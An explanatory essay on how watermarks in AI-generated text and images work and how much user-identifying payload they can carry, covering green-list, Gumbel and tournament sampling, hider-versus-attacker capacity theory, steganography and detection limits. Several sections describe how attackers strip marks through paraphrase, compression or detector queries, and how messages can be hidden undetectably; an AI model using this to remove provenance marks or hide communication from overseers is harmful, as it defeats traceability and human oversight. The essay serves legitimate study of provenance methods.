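# How much provenance information AI outputs can carry when someone tries to remove it

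## What a hidden mark is and what its capacity means

A watermark, or mark, is a pattern hidden in an output that a detector with the right key can recognise. The key is secret data shared by the system that embeds the mark and the system that looks for it. The output carrying the mark is called the host, and it may be a text, an image, a recording or the series of actions an AI agent takes. *SoK* (2024), a survey of the field by Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, traces the idea to the early thirteenth century, when papermakers added thin wire patterns to their moulds so that each sheet showed which mill had made it. Musicians and film-makers later hid digital marks in their work to deter piracy. AI developers now want similar marks for machine-made content, sometimes only to flag it and sometimes to trace it to a particular user.

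The message a mark carries is its payload, measured in bits. A zero-bit mark carries no message and shows only that it is present. Claude's text mark is a zero-bit mark. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), nothing in it leads back to a user, an organisation or a chat. A provider that wanted to trace outputs to users would need a mark that carries more, such as a user number. A 32-bit number can distinguish 2³² users, or about 4.3 billion. A good test of what marks can do is whether a 32-bit number hidden in one output can still be read after someone has tried to remove it.

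### How a key gets into the choice of words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one and appends it to the text. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about the day's weather that so far ends in "cold and". A model would almost never continue with "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" both fit, and a random number determines which one it writes.

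A number can determine the next word if the candidate words' probabilities are laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1. If "overcast" has probability 0.5, "grey" 0.3 and "windy" 0.2, then "overcast" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.5, "grey" from 0.5 to 0.8, and "windy" from 0.8 to 1. The model writes the word whose stretch contains u, a number drawn at random between 0 and 1. If u is 0.62, it writes "grey".

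A marking scheme can change where u comes from. The system computes u from the key and the preceding few words, using a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. This changes how the system uses the model's probabilities but not the probabilities themselves. Aaronson reports in *Theory and AI Alignment* that people found this counterintuitive when he explained his own scheme of this kind. A mark is distortion-free if it leaves the model's output distribution unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. Deployed text marks follow the same principle but use a more elaborate draw.

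Mantri and Wang (2026), in *Watermarking for Generative Models*, lecture notes from MIT, take the simplest case, a model with only two tokens, 1 and 0. The key is a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each position. At each position, the system writes 1 if that number, u, is no larger than the model's probability of a 1, and otherwise writes 0, so small values of u tend to go with 1s and large values with 0s. The detector recomputes each u and adds −ln u to the score for every 1 and −ln(1 − u) for every 0. In text written without the key, u is unrelated to the tokens, and the score averages 1 per token. In marked text where both tokens are equally likely, it averages 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69. After 100 tokens, the average total is about 169 for marked text and 100 for unmarked text, and chance typically moves the unmarked total by only about 10. When the model is certain of the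 next token, though, every u leads to the same choice and the gap disappears.

To add a payload, *PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shifts u by an amount that encodes the message. Adding a fixed amount to u and wrapping around at 1 leaves it uniformly random. In the simplest version, a payload bit of 0 leaves u unchanged and a payload bit of 1 adds 0.5. With a bit of 1, the u of 0.62 becomes 0.12, and the model writes "overcast" instead of "grey". A reader with the key knows the original u and can use the word to work out which bit is more likely. One word is rarely enough to determine the bit, so the reader combines evidence from many words.

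### Other ways to trace an output

A hidden mark is different from signed metadata, though people often confuse the two. Signed metadata is a note attached to a file with a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. Anthropic attaches such notes to image files that Claude produces, under an industry standard called C2PA. A note has room for a user number and much else, but it disappears when the file loses its metadata. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the ordinary causes. Free-form text has nowhere to attach a note. Mantri and Wang show the weakness of attached information with a scheme that adds a secret-key tag to the end of each text. The tag identifies every marked text and almost never fits an unmarked one, but anybody can delete it. They conclude that a useful mark has to be part of the content.

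A provider can also keep the information on its own side. It may log every output in full or store a fingerprint of each, which WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) describes as a condensed digital descriptor similar to a hash. The output then carries no hidden payload, so the limits on payload size do not apply, and the provider can record which user received even a ten-word reply. Zhao and colleagues point to other difficulties: storage, coordination between companies, and the exposure of private conversations. They also note that nobody can keep such a log for a model that others download and run themselves.

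Style detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero work without the developer's help by detecting phrasing that is more common in machine text. Zhao and colleagues found that the detectors' reported error rates, measured on limited test sets, are typically no lower than one in a thousand and are not guaranteed to hold for unfamiliar kinds of text. Most of these detectors also give no information about the user. OpenAI withdrew its classifier because of its low accuracy.

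### Four tasks and two kinds of error

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, separate four things one might want from a mark. Detection is deciding whether a mark is present. Attribution is deciding which of N users it names. Extraction is recovering the payload, and localisation is finding the part of the output that carries the mark, even after cropping. For the 32-bit example, attribution and extraction call for the same amount of information, since picking one of 2³² users and reading 32 bits come to the same choice. (Zhao and colleagues use "attribution" differently, for proof that a model produced a given output word for word.)

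A false positive is unmarked content reported as marked, or an innocent user named as the source. Zhao and colleagues define the false-positive rate for any fixed piece of content, so that only the choice of key is random. This is stricter than averaging over typical text, and the strictness is justified because a detector with a low average rate could still flag some kinds of writing far more often than others. Attribution requires a lower rate per user because each text is compared with many users. If each innocent user had a one-in-a-million chance of matching a text, a service with 4.3 billion users could expect about 4,300 false matches for that text.

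A miss is marked content that the detector fails to report. No scheme can rule out both errors in every case. Mantri and Wang consider a prompt that allows only one output. A person who writes that output produces the same string as the machine, so the detector gives both the same result, which is wrong for one of them. Guarantees against misses therefore cover only outputs with enough randomness.

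Researchers report extraction in two ways that are easy to confuse. Bit accuracy is the share of payload bits recovered correctly, and the match rate is the share of outputs whose whole payload is recovered correctly. If errors are independent, 99% bit accuracy on a 32-bit number means that all 32 bits are right only about 72% of the time, and a number with one wrong bit may belong to somebody else. Guo and colleagues hid 36 bits in 200 tokens and recovered the whole message in 91.7% of cases.

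### Measuring what an output can carry

Entropy measures how unpredictable a draw is. For outcomes with probabilities p, it equals the sum of −p log₂ p, in bits. An even choice between "overcast" and "grey" has an entropy of 1 bit. If the model favours "overcast" nine to one, the entropy drops to 0.47 bits, and if only one word is possible, it is zero. The entropy rate, written h, is the average entropy per token over a long text. A distortion-free mark can use only the model's own unpredictability to carry information. Aaronson wrote in reply to a reader that without entropy there is "nowhere to embed a watermark".

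Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. For a payload S and an output X, I(S;X) is the entropy of S minus the entropy that remains once the reader has seen X. Suppose the payload is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the reader's best guess from the output is right three times in four. The uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.81, so the output reveals 0.19 bits. How much the output reveals also depends on what else the reader knows. Suppose the system flips the payload bit whenever a random key bit is 1, then writes "overcast" if the result is 0 and "grey" if it is 1. A reader with the key learns the full bit, while a reader without it learns nothing.

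Some schemes do change the probabilities, and Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL divergence) measures by how much. For a marked distribution p and the model's own distribution q, it is the sum of p log₂(p/q). Say the model is evenly split between two words and the scheme tilts the odds to 60:40. The divergence is then 0.029 bits per choice. That is a measure of distortion and also of evidence: over 1,000 such choices it adds up to 29 bits, which typically favours the marked source over the unmarked one by a factor of about 500 million. A limit on how far the hider or the attacker may change the host before it counts as spoiled is a distortion budget, and in text it often takes this form. (Li and colleagues count in nats, which use natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

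Capacity is the largest number of payload bits per symbol that a reader can recover with error tending to zero as messages get longer, under stated limits on the hider and attacker. In the earlier example, each even choice between two words carries one payload bit. If an attacker swaps each word for the other with probability 10%, a 32-bit user number written directly into 32 choices survives intact about 3% of the time. An error-correcting code improves those odds by spreading the number over more choices with redundancy. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the longer string a codeword, to distinguish it from both the message and the mark. The capacity here is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits per choice, so even an ideal code needs about 61 choices for 32 bits. A practical code needs more, because capacity is a limit for very long messages and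 32 bits is short.

The data-processing inequality states that no processing of an output, by an attacker or a detector, can increase the information it holds about the payload. In the example, a second round of 10% swaps lowers the 0.53 bits to 0.32, and no processing of the text alone can restore what was lost. Li and colleagues conclude that no reader can recover more about a mark's payload than the generator put in. A better detector can only recover more of the information that remains in the output. If an output carries 20 bits about a 32-bit user number, 12 bits of uncertainty remain, equivalent to about 4,000 equally likely users, whatever detector the investigator uses. Outside evidence, such as a log, may reduce the number of candidates further.

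### What attackers know and what they may change

The attack channel is the process, random or deliberate, that turns the marked output into what the detector receives. A claim that a mark is robust means little unless it specifies the channel because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a channel's output need not depend on its input. For example, an attacker can discard the marked text and supply an unrelated one. No mark is then left to detect, and a detector that still reported one would be producing a false positive.

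Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows everything about the scheme except the key, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs's principle. The assumption suits hidden marks because companies publish their methods, and because a provider can change a leaked key for future outputs but can't make a leaked method secret again. Guo and colleagues let their attacker read the complete algorithm and assume only that the attacker cannot obtain the key or find it by trying every possibility.

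The weakest form of attack is ordinary processing that isn't meant to remove the mark, such as the compression, cropping, resizing and added noise that Cao and colleagues list for images. Next are random insertions, deletions and substitutions made without regard to where the mark is, which Guo and colleagues treat as the work of a non-adaptive attacker. An adaptive attacker uses knowledge of the scheme to choose the changes, and so does more damage to the payload for the same damage to the meaning. Most capacity theorems concern attackers whose changes stay within a fixed limit, whether they edit at random or by design.

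Free rewriting allows any number of words to change as long as the meaning survives. It includes paraphrase and translation, and the number of altered words is a poor measure of either. Anthropic expects some of Claude's mark to survive light editing, but acknowledges that a rewrite replacing every word removes it.

The attackers at the top of the list can also query a detector and learn whether a given change has worked. This access affects what attackers know, and it can be combined with any of the limits on editing. Zhao and colleagues note that it sometimes makes stronger removal possible, which is one argument for restricting it; Anthropic currently opens its text detector only to selected organisations. Guo and colleagues give their attackers no feedback, so their robustness results do not cover this case. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) defines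 robustness even against attackers who hold a detection key, though it still caps the fraction of the output they may corrupt.

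## The contest between hider and attacker in classical information theory

Long before language models, engineers worked out how much information a hidden mark can carry when an opponent may alter the marked work within a fixed limit. They had in mind photographs, recordings and films, where the original work, called the host, exists before the mark is added. A hider changes the host slightly to embed a payload, and an attacker then changes the result a little more to destroy the payload. Each side has a distortion budget, D₁ for the hider and D₂ for the attacker. Distortion is usually the average squared change per sample, where a sample is one pixel's brightness or one reading of a sound wave. If the hider raises or lowers every pixel by 2 units, the distortion is 4.

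### Writing around a host the reader has never seen

The reader of a mark usually lacks the original host, so they can't subtract it to find what the hider changed. Information theorists met the same problem in computer memories with defective cells, which are stuck at 0 or 1. The writing device can find the defective cells by testing, but the reading device has no record of where they are. *Channel Coding in the Presence of Side Information*, a review of the field by Keshet, Steinberg and Merhav, credits Kuznetsov and Tsybakov with posing the problem in 1974.

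A memory with three binary cells, one of them stuck, can still store two bits. The eight possible strings form four pairs of opposites: 000 with 111, 001 with 110, 010 with 101, and 011 with 100. Each pair stands for one of four messages. The two strings in a pair differ in every position, so one of them always matches the stuck cell's value, and the writer stores that one. The reader looks up which pair the string belongs to and recovers two bits without learning which cell was stuck. Even a reader who knew which cell was stuck could get no more than two bits, since only two cells work.

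The general technique is called binning. A bin is a set of codewords that all stand for the same message, and the hider picks whichever codeword in the bin best suits the host. Gel'fand and Pinsker proved in 1980 how much this can achieve:

C = max [I(U;Y) − I(U;S)]

Here S is the host, Y is what the reader receives, and U is the codeword the hider picks. The hider computes the marked output, X, from U and S. I(U;Y) is the information per sample that Y provides about U, so over n samples the reader can tell apart about 2^(n·I(U;Y)) codewords. A bin needs about 2^(n·I(U;S)) codewords before one of them is likely to suit the host. Each message has its own bin, so the number of messages is the number of codewords divided by the size of a bin, which is why the formula subtracts I(U;S) from I(U;Y). The maximum is taken over all choices of U and X that respect the limits on the hider.

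Suppose 10% of a large memory's cells are stuck, half at 0 and half at 1, and there are no other errors. The reader sees the codeword exactly, so I(U;Y) is 1 bit per cell. The codeword has to agree with the stuck cells, so I(U;S) is 0.1 bits per cell. The capacity is the difference, 0.9 bits per cell, which is again as much as a reader who knew which cells were stuck could get.

Costa applied the formula in 1983 to continuous signals. In his model the hider adds a change of power D₁ to a host with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and random noise of power D₂ is then added. Costa proved that the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + D₁/D₂) bits per sample, whatever the host's power. If D₁ and D₂ are both 1 and the host's power is 100, the capacity is 0.5 bits per sample, while a reader who treats the host as more noise gets only ½ log₂(1 + 1/101), or about 0.007. The hider can't reach capacity by cancelling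 the host in advance. As TU Berlin's *Dirty-Paper Coding and Lattice Precoding* explains, that means adding the host's negative to the signal, which here takes a power of 101 out of a budget of 1.

Rounding shows roughly why. The hider rounds a pixel's brightness to the nearest even number to hide a 0, or to the nearest odd number to hide a 1. The reader only checks whether the number is even or odd. The hider never moves a pixel by more than one unit, whether its brightness was 7 or 207. Costa's codeword is the hider's change plus a fraction D₁/(D₁ + D₂) of the host, so the codeword includes less of the host when the channel is noisier. Cohen and Lapidoth note in *The Gaussian Watermarking Game* that a refined form of rounding reaches capacity in several settings if the reader knows the statistics of the attack.

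### Two budgets and an order of play

Noise does not adapt to the hider's method, but an attacker can. O'Sullivan, Moulin and Ettinger (1998), in *Information theoretic analysis of steganography*, therefore treated hiding as a game, and O'Sullivan and Moulin (2003), in *Information-theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding*, worked out its value:

C = max over hiding methods, min over attacks, of [I(U;Y|K) − I(U;S|K)]

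The formula takes the same difference as Gel'fand and Pinsker's. K is whatever the hider and reader share, such as a key, and the vertical bar means "given". The hider moves first, because the attacker is assumed to know the method. The attacker then picks the attack within the distortion limit D₂ that leaves the least information.

The best attack is a form of compression. Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics behind lossy formats such as JPEG and MP3, gives the fewest bits that can describe a signal if the copy may differ from it by a set amount. An ideal compressor keeps only the information needed to stay within that amount. An attacker who wants the output to reveal as little as possible while staying within D₂ solves the same minimisation problem. Anyone who compresses the host well may therefore damage the mark, even without meaning to. Ordinary compression isn't always the worst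 attack, though. Cohen and Lapidoth give Gaussian hosts with correlated neighbouring samples as an exception.

When both budgets are small beside the host's power, the game has the same value as Costa's channel:

C ≈ ½ log₂(1 + D₁/D₂)

Equal budgets give 0.5 bits per sample, so a 32-bit user number needs at least 64 samples. If the attacker has ten times the hider's budget, the rate falls to about 0.069 bits and the number needs about 465 samples. At a hundred times the budget, the rate is about 0.007 bits and the number needs about 4,460 samples. Once the attacker is well ahead, each doubling of D₂ roughly halves the rate. Even at 0.007 bits per sample, a host with a million independent samples could hold about 7,000 bits, enough for more than two hundred user numbers. But real images hold the equivalent of far fewer than a million independent samples, and *Information-theoretic analysis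 of information hiding* reports that many systems in the literature of its day ran far below capacity.

This theorem favours the hider's side by assuming that the reader knows which attack took place and can tune the decoding to it. Keshet and colleagues think this may be too optimistic, and an investigator who has only a suspicious picture does seem unlikely to know the attack. Somekh-Baruch and Merhav (2002), in *On the capacity game of public watermarking systems*, analyse a harsher game, in which the attacker knows the hiding strategy but the hider and reader know nothing of the attack. They still obtain a "single-letter" formula, which involves a single sample instead of ever longer sequences, so there is some hope of computing it. Their later work extends the result to attacks that treat many samples jointly. According to Keshet and colleagues, it agrees with O'Sullivan and Moulin's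 result wherever the two models overlap, which means that knowing the attack does not raise the achievable rate in those cases.

In the "public" game, the reader lacks the original host but still holds a secret key. In the "private" game, the reader has both. Cohen and Lapidoth prove that the two games have the same capacity for a Gaussian host, so storing every unmarked original would not increase the payload, though it might make decoding simpler for the provider.

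### The full Gaussian formula and where it reaches zero

The small-distortion formula never reaches zero, however strong the attacker. That can't be right, since an attacker with a large enough budget can erase the host. Cohen and Lapidoth give the exact value for a Gaussian host of power σ²:

C = max over A of ½ log₂(1 + b·c/D₂)

b = D₁ − (A − σ² − D₁)²/(4σ²)

c = 1 − D₂/A

A is the power of the marked signal. The hider chooses it within the range from (σ − √D₁)² to (σ + √D₁)², and it must exceed D₂ for any payload to survive. The hider can use part of the budget to amplify the host, which helps because a fixed D₂ does less harm to a stronger signal, and b is what remains for the message. The factor c is the share of the signal's amplitude that the best attack leaves. With small budgets, almost everything goes to the message, c is close to 1, and the formula reduces to the simpler one.

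For a host of power 100 and a hider with a budget of 1, the formulas give these rates in bits per sample:

| Attacker's budget D₂ | ½ log₂(1 + D₁/D₂) | Full formula | Samples needed for 32 bits (full formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.496 | 65 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.062 | 515 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.0073 | about 4,400 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.0005 | about 59,000 |
| 121 | 0.006 | 0 | no number is enough |

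Capacity is zero once D₂ reaches (σ + √D₁)², which is 121 here. The marked signal's power can't exceed that value, and replacing a signal with silence causes distortion equal to its power, so an attacker allowed a distortion of 121 can blank the whole output. Just below the threshold, the rate is tiny but positive. At D₂ = 100, a million samples can still hold about 540 bits.

The amplification matters most near the threshold. Early versions of O'Sullivan and Moulin's result fixed A at σ² + D₁, which would give about 0.00007 bits at D₂ = 100, less than a seventh of the correct value. Cohen and Lapidoth traced the error to an attack that would exceed the distortion limit against a stronger signal. O'Sullivan and Moulin's updated result agrees with Cohen and Lapidoth's.

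Capacity can also reach zero because of how one words the budget. The figures above assume that the attacker must stay within D₂ on every output. Suppose instead that the limit applies only to the average over many outputs. With a D₂ of 1 the attacker can then blank one output in 121 and leave the rest alone. No code, however long, gets a payload through a blank output, so the error rate never tends to zero, and by definition the capacity is zero. Yet against this attacker the reader still recovers more than 99% of payloads. A capacity of zero is a statement about guarantees, and a mark can be useful without one. (O'Sullivan and Moulin also use average budgets, but their attacker handles each sample separately and so can't stake a whole output on one toss of a coin.)

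The attacker must stay within the budget D₂ on every output, but an attack whose strength is set by the average power of marked signals will exceed it on louder ones. If the attacker instead adjusts to each signal's exact power, the attack stays within the budget, but the reader can work out that power from the attacked version. The hider could then use loudness to carry extra payload. Cohen and Lapidoth's attacker sorts signals into a fixed number of loudness bands and uses one setting for each. With 16 bands, the reader learns at most 4 bits from the choice of band, which adds practically nothing to the rate over a million samples. The attacker has to examine the entire sequence to find the band, so no rule that treats each sample alone will work. An attacker who only adds independent noise, without examining the signal, does even worse and leaves the rate in the table's second column.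 At D₂ = 50, that rate is twice what the best attack leaves.

### Marks that nobody may notice

With a fixed distortion per sample, payload grows in proportion to length. A stricter limit applies when the mark's existence must also stay secret. This is the case in steganography, which hides messages in innocent-looking material from an observer looking for statistical traces.

If the hider alters a small share ε of n samples, the payload is roughly proportional to nε. The trace, measured by the KL divergence between marked and unmarked outputs, is roughly proportional to nε², because divergence grows with the square of a small shift in a distribution. To keep the trace fixed as the host gets longer, the hider must shrink ε in proportion to 1/√n, so the payload grows only as √n, a result known as the square-root law. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives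 the example of a host four times as long, which holds only twice the payload at the same risk of detection. If 10,000 samples can safely hold 32 bits, a million can hold 320, whereas a fixed distortion per sample would allow 3,200.

In one variant of the law, *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) gives √n·log n bits for a host that reaches the reader without noise. The extra factor arises because the positions of the altered samples also carry information. Choosing which 100 of 10,000 samples to alter, for example, can convey about 800 bits. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking such results "with a pinch of salt", since other respectable models allow payloads proportional to n, and the disagreement is over which hiding methods are realistic. Harmsen and Pearlman's *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) defines capacity relative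 to a particular detector, and points out that typical detectors check a batch of emailed images one by one rather than using the whole sequence.

A mark that leaves no statistical trace can carry a payload proportional to n. Cachin proposed measuring security by the KL divergence between the distributions of hosts and marked outputs. He called a system perfect if the divergence is zero, because no statistical test can then beat guessing. For long sequences, he required only that the divergence per sample tend to zero. Wang and Moulin object in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that this allows the total divergence to grow without limit. If the total grew as √n, a million samples would have a divergence of only 0.001 bits each but 1,000 bits in all, enough to make an observer almost certain that the mark is present.

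Wang and Moulin therefore require the two distributions to be identical, and they show that a positive rate is still possible. They start with an ordinary mark that preserves how often each value occurs in the host. The order of the values might still reveal the mark, so the hider and reader share a secret random reordering of the positions. In a host with independent samples, every order of the same values is equally likely, so the shuffled mark looks like any other host. The requirement can reduce capacity, but it doesn't when all host values are equally likely and the distortion measure treats them alike, as with a string of fair coin flips in which the hider may change a tenth of the bits.

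However, the hider must know the host's distribution exactly. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* argues that nobody knows this distribution for digital photographs, and that perfect systems for them will probably never exist. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, therefore treats the law as a robust rule of thumb for imperfect systems.

The square-root law of steganography mostly does not constrain AI watermarks. Companies announce their watermarks, so they are not trying to hide that one is present, and a provider that accepts a small fixed change per token can let the total statistical trace grow with the length of the text. A distortion-free watermark also avoids the law, because any single output meets Cachin's condition for perfect security.

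### Where AI outputs depart from the theory

The theorems assume that the host's statistics are known and usually that its samples are independent. Wang and Moulin call independence a simplifying approximation, and it is a poor one for words in a sentence. Harmsen and Pearlman's general formula doesn't require independence, but they reintroduce simplifications to study particular cases. AI text fits the assumption of known statistics unusually well during generation, because the provider's system computes the probability of every next token. But somebody who checks the text later usually lacks the prompt and can't recompute those probabilities.

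Assuming a Gaussian host also favors the hider. Cohen and Lapidoth prove that, of all hosts with a given power and reasonably regular statistics, one with independent Gaussian samples is the easiest to mark, since it has the most entropy for the hider to use. They contrast it with a host whose samples take only two values, such as +10 and −10. With D₁ and D₂ both equal to 1, the Gaussian formula gives about 0.5 bits per sample. In the two-valued host, an attacker can undo small changes by restoring every sample to the nearer permitted value. The hider can therefore only flip samples from one value to the other, which limits the rate to at most 0.08 bits per sample. Text is more like this host than the Gaussian one, because a writer can replace a word but can't change it by a tiny amount.

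Squared error is a worse fit. If the Gaussian host from the table is a recording of hiss, an attacker could delay it by one sample without any listener noticing. Because neighbouring samples are independent, the average squared change would be about 200, compared with about 101 for blanking the recording. A theorem with D₂ set at 10 excludes the delay, but a real attacker could still use it. Paraphrase raises the same problem in text. The theorems therefore don't give a safe lower limit on what survives in practice, and attackers who must preserve meaning need a separate treatment.

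Later theory did most to relax the assumption that attacks are memoryless, meaning that they handle each symbol separately. A rewriting program violates this assumption because it reads a whole paragraph before it changes a word. The results of Cohen and Lapidoth and of Somekh-Baruch and Merhav cover such attackers, provided that their changes stay within a numerical limit.

The most important difference is that in the classical game the hider receives a finished host, and D₁ limits how far the marked version can depart from it. Wang and Moulin briefly consider a hider who is free to choose the host. That hider has no original to stay close to and only has to produce objects that follow the right distribution. Wang and Moulin set this case aside because in many applications somebody else supplies the host, and because real hosts have distributions too complicated to sample from. Neither reason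 applies to a company that runs a language model, since it generates the text itself and can sample from the model's distribution.

A hider can embed more by generating the data than by altering finished data, as an example with coin flips shows. Suppose the hider receives a finished string of fair flips and may change at most a tenth of them. With no attacker, the hider can embed 0.47 bits per flip, according to a formula by Barron, Chen and Wornell that Keshet and colleagues report. A hider who generates the string can instead scramble the payload with random key bits and use the result as the flips. This carries a full bit per flip, and nobody without the key can distinguish the string from fair flips.

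Generating whole outputs until one matches the message would be impractical, though. Wang and Moulin describe a perfectly secure scheme of Cachin's in which the hider searches ready-made hosts for one whose hash, a short digest computed from the content, equals the message. For a 32-bit user number, the search would take about 4.3 billion tries on average. Text marks avoid this search by working token by token.

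The classical setting still applies to a mark added to an image after generation, with D₁ as the limit. For a distortion-free mark made during generation, the entropy rate h replaces D₁.

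## How many bits unedited AI text can carry

The share of a model's entropy that can carry payload depends on how the system encodes the mark in the model's word choices and on what whoever decodes it knows about the words the model could have written instead.

### Favouring a green list

The simplest method raises the odds of some words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known version in 2023. At each step, the system hashes the key together with the preceding few tokens and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fixed share γ of all tokens, and a red list. It then adds a constant δ to the model's score for every green token. Wang (2025), in *Watermarking GenAI (Part 2)*, presents this as a change to the softmax, the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities. If G is the total probability of the green tokens, a token of probability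 p ends up with

p·e^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)·G) if it is green

p / (1 + (e^δ − 1)·G) if it is red

In the sentence about the weather, "overcast" had a probability of 0.5, "grey" 0.3 and "windy" 0.2. If only "grey" is green and δ is 2, its probability rises to 0.76.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many of the N tokens are green. Goldwasser, in *Watermarking Notes*, gives the test statistic:

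z = (green tokens − γN) / √(Nγ(1 − γ))

Unmarked text has a z-score of about 0. When γ is one half, a 200-token text with 130 green tokens has a z-score of 4.24. About one unmarked text in 90,000 would score that high by chance.

This method changes how often the model writes each word, even when averaged over keys. Suppose a word has probability 0.9, the only alternative has 0.1, and the hash makes each of them green half the time. When both have the same colour, their probabilities don't change. When the colours differ, a δ of 2 raises the common word's probability to 0.985 if that word is green and lowers it to 0.55 if the other is. The average over all four cases is 0.83, down from 0.9. A smaller δ changes the probabilities less but leaves a weaker signal.

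### Letting the key settle the draw

Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, recalls proposing a method without this cost at OpenAI in 2022, and never publishing a paper about it. As Aaronson explained to Filan (2023) in an interview, the system gives every candidate token i a pseudorandom number rᵢ between 0 and 1, which depends on the key and the preceding tokens. It then writes the token with the largest value of

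rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the model's probability for that token. If "overcast" gets 0.62, "grey" 0.90 and "windy" 0.40, the values are 0.38, 0.70 and 0.01, and the model writes "grey".

The rule picks each token with exactly the model's probability. The quantity −ln rᵢ acts as a random waiting time with an average of 1, and dividing it by pᵢ gives the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate pᵢ. The token with the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is the one whose event comes first. Because the rates add up to 1, each token comes first with probability pᵢ. The method is usually called Gumbel sampling, after an equivalent calculation that statisticians call the Gumbel-max trick.

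For each token in a text, the detector looks up its r and adds −ln(1 − r) to the score. Unmarked text averages 1 per token. In marked text the chosen tokens tend to have a high r, and the effect is stronger for less likely tokens. A chosen token of probability 0.9 scores 1.07 on average, one of probability 0.5 scores 1.5, and one of 0.25 scores 2.08. A token of probability 1 averages 1, the same as in unmarked text. Aaronson therefore specifies a model running at a nonzero temperature, since at temperature zero a model always writes its most likely token and the key cannot affect the choice.

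### Tournaments between candidate words

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method behind Gemini's text mark. Claude's mark is a version of it. The system hashes the key and the last four tokens into a seed and uses it to assign every token a score g of 0 or 1 for each of m rounds. It then draws 2^m candidates from the model's distribution, with repeats allowed, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the candidate with the higher first-round score advances, and a coin flip breaks ties. The system then pairs the winners at random and compares their second-round scores, and so on until one token is left, which the model writes.

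A single round changes the probability of token x from p(x) to

p(x)·(1 + g(x) − G)

where G is now the total probability of tokens that score 1. If only "grey" scores 1, its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.51. Under another seed it might score 0 and lose out. Over all seeds, g(x) and G both average one half, so they cancel and the token keeps its original probability.

The cancellation works only when each match has two candidates. With three, the word that has probability 0.9 and a single rival wins 88% of the time on average, rather than 90%. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as an option for users who want a stronger mark and will accept some loss of quality.

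Tournaments generally use 30 rounds. Running every match would take more than a billion candidates per word, so a system can instead apply the one-round formula to the probabilities thirty times. The detector averages the g scores over all tokens and rounds. The average is 0.5 for unmarked text and 0.625 for a single round on an even choice between two words. Each round leaves less randomness in the choice of word, so later rounds add less evidence. In tests on small open models, tournament-marked text was easier to detect than Gumbel-marked text of the same length, especially at low temperatures. The difference was smaller at higher entropy.

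### What an unchanged distribution covers

Gumbel sampling and two-way tournaments preserve the distribution of each token, averaged over seeds, but not necessarily the distribution of a whole answer. If the same four tokens occur twice in one answer, they produce the same seed, and the mark favours the same next words both times. Earlier researchers had found that this can make a model repeat itself in a loop. SynthID-Text avoids this by leaving a token unmarked if its four-token context has already appeared in the answer. The distribution of the whole answer then also matches the unmarked model's.

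Several answers together can still differ from what the unmarked model would have produced. Under Gumbel sampling, the key and the context determine the next word, so a user who asks for ten versions of a poem may get less variety than usual. Tournament sampling leaves some randomness in the choice, and Dathathri and colleagues found that it lost less variety for the same detectability. A provider can extend the guarantee to K answers by remembering the contexts from all of them, but this takes more computation and weakens the mark. The version in Gemini guarantees this only for single answers.

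Readers don't seem to notice the watermark in ordinary chat. Across about 20 million Gemini responses, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02% between watermarked and unwatermarked models, which is within chance. This is good evidence about ordinary chat, but it can't rule out harm to a small class of answers, such as those that depend on one exact date.

### The misses no detector can avoid

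Whichever method a provider picks, a detector will miss marked answers if the model has too few ways to word them. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, calculate the smallest possible share of misses. They cap the false-positive rate for any fixed text at α. If Q(x) is the probability that the model writes text x, a distortion-free mark has

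miss probability ≥ sum over all texts x of (Q(x) − α)₊

where the subscript plus sign means that negative terms count as zero.

A person could write any text x without the model, so the detector may flag x under at most a share α of keys. The probability that the model writes x and the detector flags it is therefore at most α. It is also at most Q(x), the probability that the model writes x. When Q(x) is larger than α, the model writes x undetected with probability at least Q(x) − α.

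Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model replies "The capital of Australia is Canberra" with probability 0.9. If α is 0.01, the detector can detect that reply in at most 1 of 100 marked answers, although the model gives it in 90, so at least 89% of marked answers go undetected.

For an α of 0.01, the bound falls to zero after just seven choices between two equally likely words, because each possible text then has probability 1/128, which is below α. For an α of one in a million, twenty such choices are enough. Ordinary detectors need far more text, partly because they add up weak evidence from each token instead of treating the text as a whole.

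He et al. also construct schemes that reach the bound. In their smallest example, the model can write a, b or c with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and α is 1/4. The key supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The system writes a if the number is below 1/4, b if it is between 1/4 and 1/2, and c if it is between 1/2 and 2/3. Above 2/3, it writes a with probability 3/4 and b otherwise, which gives all three texts their original probabilities overall. The detector flags a text only if the number falls in the range assigned to that text. It flags nothing when the number is above 2/3, so it misses one output in three.

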